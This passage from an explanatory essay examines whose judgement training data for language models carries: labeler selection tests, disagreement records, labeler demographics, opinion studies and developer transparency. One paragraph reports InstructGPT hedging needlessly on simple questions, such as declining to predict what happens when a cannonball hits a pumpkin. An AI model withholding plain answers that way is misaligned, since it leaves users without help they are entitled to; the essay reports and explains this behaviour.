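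A distribution of labels shows how many people disagree but not who they are. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) keeps each label linked to the person who gave it, so that a developer can choose whose views count. The study used 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people for toxicity from 0 to 4. Its model learned to predict how each of the 17,280 raters would score a new comment. It used that person's earlier ratings and details such as race, gender and politics.

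The developer then specifies a jury of 12, perhaps with six women and six men. The software draws many juries that fit, predicts each juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and reports the median jury's result. When online moderators designed juries for this task, their choices changed 14% of the decisions. Their juries included 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the original data did.

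Predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a model that predicts the same rating of a comment for everyone. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. But the jurors are simulated, so none of them has read the comment. Gordon and colleagues warn that the model may fill gaps in its data on a small group with the views of people it treats as similar, which could erase the differences the jury is meant to represent. Their results also cover only ratings, and for edited replies a simulated jury could at most help choose among texts people had already written.

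### One answer or several

The main argument for settling on one answer is that the model has to give the user an answer. If the answer is to refreeze the chicken in 70 training targets and to cook it first in 30, a model that fits them well will give each answer at about those rates. Two users with the same question could then get conflicting advice by chance, and neither would know that the labelers had disagreed. Consistency also matters for rules that people need to rely on, such as those for when a model should refuse a request.

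A team that discards overruled answers can't easily revisit its decisions or find out whether one group of labelers is usually overruled. Some questions also shouldn't have a single answer. Someone deciding whether to lend money to a brother, for example, may get more help from the reasons on both sides than from the answer that three out of five labelers chose.

These arguments mostly apply to different stages, so a team can usually act on both. It can store every first answer and train on only one of them where the product needs a policy. Where the right answer depends on the user, it can write a single target reply that asks the user a question or sets out the alternatives. Training on contradictory replies makes sense only where variety does no harm, as with recipes or poems.

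### A record of one disagreement

The food project's leads find about six disagreements over main advice a week. At ten minutes each, full records take an hour. This is the record for the chicken question:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | "I thawed raw chicken in the fridge yesterday. Can I freeze it again?" |
| Model's draft | Yes, though the texture may suffer. Both labelers saw it. |
| Guideline version | 2.3 |
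| Labeler 04, first answer | Freeze it again raw, because American official advice allows it. |
| Labeler 17, first answer | Cook it first, because British official advice says not to refreeze raw meat. |
| After reading each other's replies | Neither changed the answer. Both said it depends on the country. |
| Cause | Missing information, and no rule on which country's advice to use |
| Fact check | The food-safety specialist confirmed both sources. |
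| Decision | Give the stricter advice first, then mention that some countries allow more. |
| Decider | The product lead, because the choice is about how cautious to be |
| Remaining objection | Labeler 04 thinks American users will cook food they could safely refreeze. |
| Final target | "Cook the chicken first, then freeze it. Some countries' official advice, including that of the United States, allows you to refreeze it raw if it thawed in the fridge." |
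| Change to the guideline | Version 3.0 adds a rule for conflicting official advice. |

If the app later starts recording each user's country, the leads can search for decisions that depended on the country being unknown and replace those targets. Labeler 04's answer, which the team will already have, will then be the right one for American users.

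## Finding out whose judgement the data carries

The food project has a record of who settled the chicken question and whose answer was rejected. It has no record of which applicants failed the entrance test but would have objected to a rule. Excluding these applicants can affect the data more than any vote among the people hired.

For example, the researchers' rule for the question about soup left on the stove overnight is to tell the user to throw it away and not to estimate the risk unless the user asks. Suppose 40% of applicants would rather add that the risk is small and leave the choice to the user.

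### Who can overrule whom

The researchers write the rule and use it to answer the test items, so applicants with the other view lose a mark whenever the issue comes up. Those who pass work from drafts by a model trained on earlier targets, which probably followed the same rule. If they add a sentence about the risk, colleagues can outvote them or an adjudicator can delete it. Adding it also counts as an error on the hidden gold items, so people who keep doing so may have to retrain.

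| Person | Can overrule | Can be overruled by |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher who writes the rule and the test answers | Everyone below | The company's management |
| Adjudicator | Labelers who disagree | The researchers |
| Two labelers who agree | A third who doesn't | The adjudicator and the researchers |
| One labeler | The model's draft | Colleagues, the adjudicator and the researchers |
| Rejected applicant | Nobody | The researchers, through the test |

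Labelers' answers move towards the draft even though nobody has to follow it. The people who send in questions also have some influence, because labelers only judge questions that someone has asked. For InstructGPT, most of those people were OpenAI's customers. The company had picked them from a waiting list that began with its own employees, according to Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

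In that project, Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and the finished model hedged even on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say for certain. The researchers suspect that their instruction was partly to blame, though they didn't test this. If they are right, the preference for hedging in the labelers' choices came from the researchers.

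### From 40% of applicants to 2% of votes

A few assumptions are enough to work out how the entrance test affects the soup question. Each applicant gets 40 items drawn at random from a large bank. For 60% of the bank, a document or calculation settles the answer, and every applicant matches the researchers 85% of the time. The other 40% is contested. On those items, applicants who share the researchers' view still match them 85% of the time, but those who don't share it match them only 35% of the time. Over the whole test, applicants who don't share the view therefore match the researchers on 65% of items on average (0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 35%).

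With a cutoff of 75%, an applicant needs 30 matches. The chance of passing is 97.0% for people who share the researchers' view and 12.1% for the others. Out of 1,000 applicants, about 582 of the first 600 pass and 49 of the other 400. The second group's share of those who pass is

$$q=\frac{0.4\times 0.1215}{0.4\times 0.1215+0.6\times 0.9701}\approx 0.077$$

If the team hires at random from those who pass, and three randomly chosen labelers vote on the soup question according to their own views, the second group wins with probability

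$$3q^2-2q^3\approx 0.017$$

A view held by 40% of applicants wins 1.7% of the votes. It would have won 35% if the team had hired applicants without a test, so the test causes most of the drop, before anyone labels an item.

The team could instead admit people based on the settled items alone. If it uses 24 of these and requires 18 matches, 94.3% of each group pass, and the second group stays at 40% of the pool. Applicants also answer 16 contested items, which the team scores separately.

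| Share for the view that 40% of applicants hold | One score for all items | Contested items scored separately |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers hired | 7.7% | 40% |
| Three-person votes won, without a draft | 1.7% | 35% |
| Three-person votes won, with a draft | 0.4% | 10% |
| Cases won when an adjudicator settles disagreements between two labelers | 0.6% | 16% |

The third row assumes that the draft follows the researchers' rule and that each labeler who dislikes the rule independently accepts half of such drafts. The last row assumes that nobody sees a draft and that the adjudicator shares the researchers' view, so the other view wins only if both labelers hold it.

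The exact figures depend on how the team builds the test. If every applicant gets exactly 24 settled and 16 contested items, the second group falls to 5.6% of the pool and wins 0.9% of votes. With the original random draw and a 70% cutoff, it makes up 17% of the pool and wins 8% of votes.

Hiring practice can matter even more. A team of 20 drawn at random from those who pass has one or two people with the second view on average, and about one team in five has none. If a team has only one, that person can never win a three-person vote. A team made up of the 20 highest scorers out of 1,000 applicants will almost certainly have nobody with the second view, even though people with either view are equally good at the settled items.

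Even if the team scores contested items separately, it still has to choose a rule for the soup question, and labelers who dislike the rule still have to follow it. But the researchers would know that 40% of applicants disagreed with them, and could take that into account before making the rule final.

A team that has already hired people can look for the same effect in its files. It needs the answers to the contested questions from everyone who took the test, including those who failed. It can compare these with the answers labelers give before they see a draft, and with the final targets. If 40% of applicants would mention the small risk but only 8% of labelers would, the test or the hiring screened out most of the people who held that view. If 40% of labelers would mention it but few final targets do, the cause is the draft, the guideline or the way the team settles disagreements.

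### Two pools from 2022

Few developers have published enough to make even part of this comparison. OpenAI sent its InstructGPT contractors a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 of about 40 replied. *Decoding Alignment* summarises some details Anthropic gave about the people who compared its models' answers in the same year.

| | OpenAI's 19 respondents | Anthropic's crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American, the rest from seven other countries | All based in the United States |
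| Age | 74% under 35, none 65 or over | About 80% aged 45 or under |
| Education | 89% with an undergraduate or master's degree | Over 70% with such a degree |
| Main basis for selection | Screening test | Amount of work done |

Anthropic didn't filter people by agreement and mostly let them decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmless, so the effect worked out above doesn't apply to its pool. But Anthropic favoured the people who did the most work, and they may differ from the rest in ways that nobody measured.

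Sparse details like these are easily distorted. *Decoding Alignment* reports that 53% of OpenAI's labelers were based in Southeast Asia, but in the original survey that was the share who described their ethnicity as Southeast Asian. Filipinos were the only nationality from the region. The published list of ethnicities had no South Asian category, so some of the Bangladeshi labelers probably chose Southeast Asian as the closest option.

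OpenAI also checked whether its models had learned only the tastes of the people who labeled the training data. The unscreened contractors it hired for comparison preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labelers did. In a second check, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of people in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of people in the remaining group 69.6% of the time. The small gap suggests that the models had learned mostly what the labelers had in common.

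Both checks drew only on the company's usual sources of labor. All five groups had passed the same screening, and the unscreened contractors came from the same two vendors. The comparison with GPT-3 was also too easy to reveal disagreements over values. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, GPT-3 replied with four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT explained the list. Two people who would argue about the soup would both prefer the explanation. To find out whether the screening had removed a point of view, OpenAI would have needed to have screened and unscreened contractors choose between two good answers that differed on a contested point.

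### Opinions in the finished models

Researchers can also start from the finished model and ask whose opinions its answers resemble. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) put questions from American opinion polls to language models and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. The gap between the models and these groups was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. The gap remained when the researchers told a model to answer like a member of a particular group. The models poorly reflected the opinions of some groups, including people over 65 and widowed people.

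None of OpenAI's 19 respondents was 65 or over, but that doesn't prove that the hiring caused the gap, because older people may also have written less of the text that models learn from first. Comparing models before and after later training gives better evidence that this training plays a part. *Decoding Alignment* reports that, in the study, the untuned models were closer to people with low incomes and moderate views, while the tuned ones were closer to liberal, well-educated people with high incomes. The change could have come from the labelers, the guideline or the prompts, and poll answers can't show which.

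The models that Santurkar and colleagues tested are now several generations old, but *Decoding Alignment* cites a 2025 study by Buyl and others with similar results for newer ones. It also describes two studies that are about values in general more than political opinion. One found that public preference datasets contain much more about obtaining information than about well-being or civic life. The other examined real conversations with Claude and found that the model mostly expressed values related to competence and service, while its users expressed a wider range. Some of that difference is expected because people mostly ask an assistant for help with a task.

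### What developers and researchers report

Outsiders usually can't trace such a result back to its source. *Decoding Alignment* searched the public documents of six model families from five companies for answers to ten questions, and graded each answer from 0 for no information to 4 for complete. Only the early documents for GPT, Claude and Llama contained detailed answers, and later ones contained much less or nothing. For Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, the survey found nothing on how the companies hired or prepared the people who judged the models' answers. For three of the six families, it found no statement of who had chosen the aims of training.

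The survey covers documents up to August 2025, and one person did the grading. It suggests several reasons for the decline besides commercial secrecy. Companies now write more about new abilities, they may have changed little about how they collect human feedback, and models generate much of the training data. The last reason makes the missing details more important, because if a model judges most of the answers, an outsider needs to know whose decisions it learned from and who wrote its instructions.

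Academic papers have had similar gaps for years. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2020) examined papers in which researchers trained software to classify Twitter posts. The follow-up, *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021), drew a random sample of papers from a much wider range of subjects. The table covers only the papers for which researchers had collected new human labels.

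| No information on | Twitter studies (74 papers) | Many subjects (45 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Who labeled the items | 24% | 42% |
| How the labelers trained | 85% | 84% |
| What written instructions they had | 47% | 49% |
| Whether several people labeled the same items | 46% | 69% |

Eleven of the Twitter studies used crowdworkers, and none reported how much the workers were paid. A team may have trained its labelers well without reporting it. Reported details are also hard to find. In the second audit, all the readers initially gave the same answer only 48% of the time, mostly because some had missed a detail that others had found. They then settled their differences by discussion.

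These papers are about training classifiers, so the exact rates may not apply to language models' training data. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) extends the same kind of audit to language-technology papers from 2018 to 2025, and also checks whether they report their annotators' gender and nationality.

### Should a small group decide?

A developer has good reasons to keep control of the rules. If a user gets food poisoning after following the model's advice, people will blame the company, not the labeler who approved a similar reply. When people want different answers, the company also can't satisfy them all. OpenAI argues in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that explicit rules give more people something concrete to examine, question and improve. A developer could add that 40 well-trained people who talk to the researchers every day will apply such rules more consistently than thousands who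 never do. Ouyang and colleagues kept their team small partly for that reason.

Critics object that a company and a few dozen contractors are deciding contested questions for people who didn't choose them for the task. *Decoding Alignment* calls the result "corporate alignment", because commercial aims may differ from what society wants. Some developers have shared part of this concern. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they weren't claiming that they, their labelers or their customers were the right source of preferences. Anthropic's researchers wrote the same year that researchers alone shouldn't choose the aims, and suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise might oversee the choice.

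A developer can get consistent answers without screening out people who dislike a rule, because gold items show whether labelers follow it. But hiring more varied labelers doesn't by itself meet the critics' objection, because thousands of people from many countries who follow the company's rule on soup will give the same answer as 40 contractors. A more varied group can change the data only if its members may give their own opinions or help write the rule.

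PRISM, a dataset from 2024, links people's ratings of model answers to survey information about the people who gave them, so that others can see how preferences vary. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a larger collection, Community Alignment, with 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education, and were told to follow their own opinion instead of an outside standard. Half completed 26 conversations or fewer, but one completed 249. Even in a pool this varied, the busiest annotators can have much more influence on the data than the rest unless developers correct for it.

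In a project with Anthropic, about 1,000 adults, all of them American, helped write the principles used to train a model. According to *Decoding Alignment*, that model showed less social bias than one trained on principles Anthropic had written itself, and it was more willing to respond on contentious topics.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with the rules it had already written in its Model Spec. It found that they largely agreed with the document, and it changed some passages where they didn't. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and set some aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. OpenAI released the survey data, so other researchers can look for groups that disagreed.

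People can broadly agree with a long document and still disagree sharply about a single rule, such as whether to mention a small risk. The participants could point out a problem, as a labeler can in a calibration session, but OpenAI decided what to do about it. This falls well short of what the critics want, though it may be reasonable for a company that has to answer for its model.

### Facts an outsider would need

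A developer could publish the following without revealing any labeler's identity or the training data itself:

- The guideline, with its earlier versions, and the job titles of the people who wrote it and ruled on hard cases.
- The entrance test's cutoff, who answered its items first, and how often those people agreed before discussing them.
- How many people applied and how many passed, with both groups' answers to the contested items.
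- The number of labelers and how much of the work the busiest tenth did.
- Their countries, languages, ages and relevant qualifications, with the number who declined to answer.
- Their pay and the time allowed for each item.
- Where the prompts came from, and which of them the team left out.
- Whether labelers saw a draft before deciding, and how often people who worked without one reached a different answer.
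- How many people judged each item, how often they disagreed, and who settled it.
- The share of targets that no person checked, and which human decisions the model that produced them had learned from.
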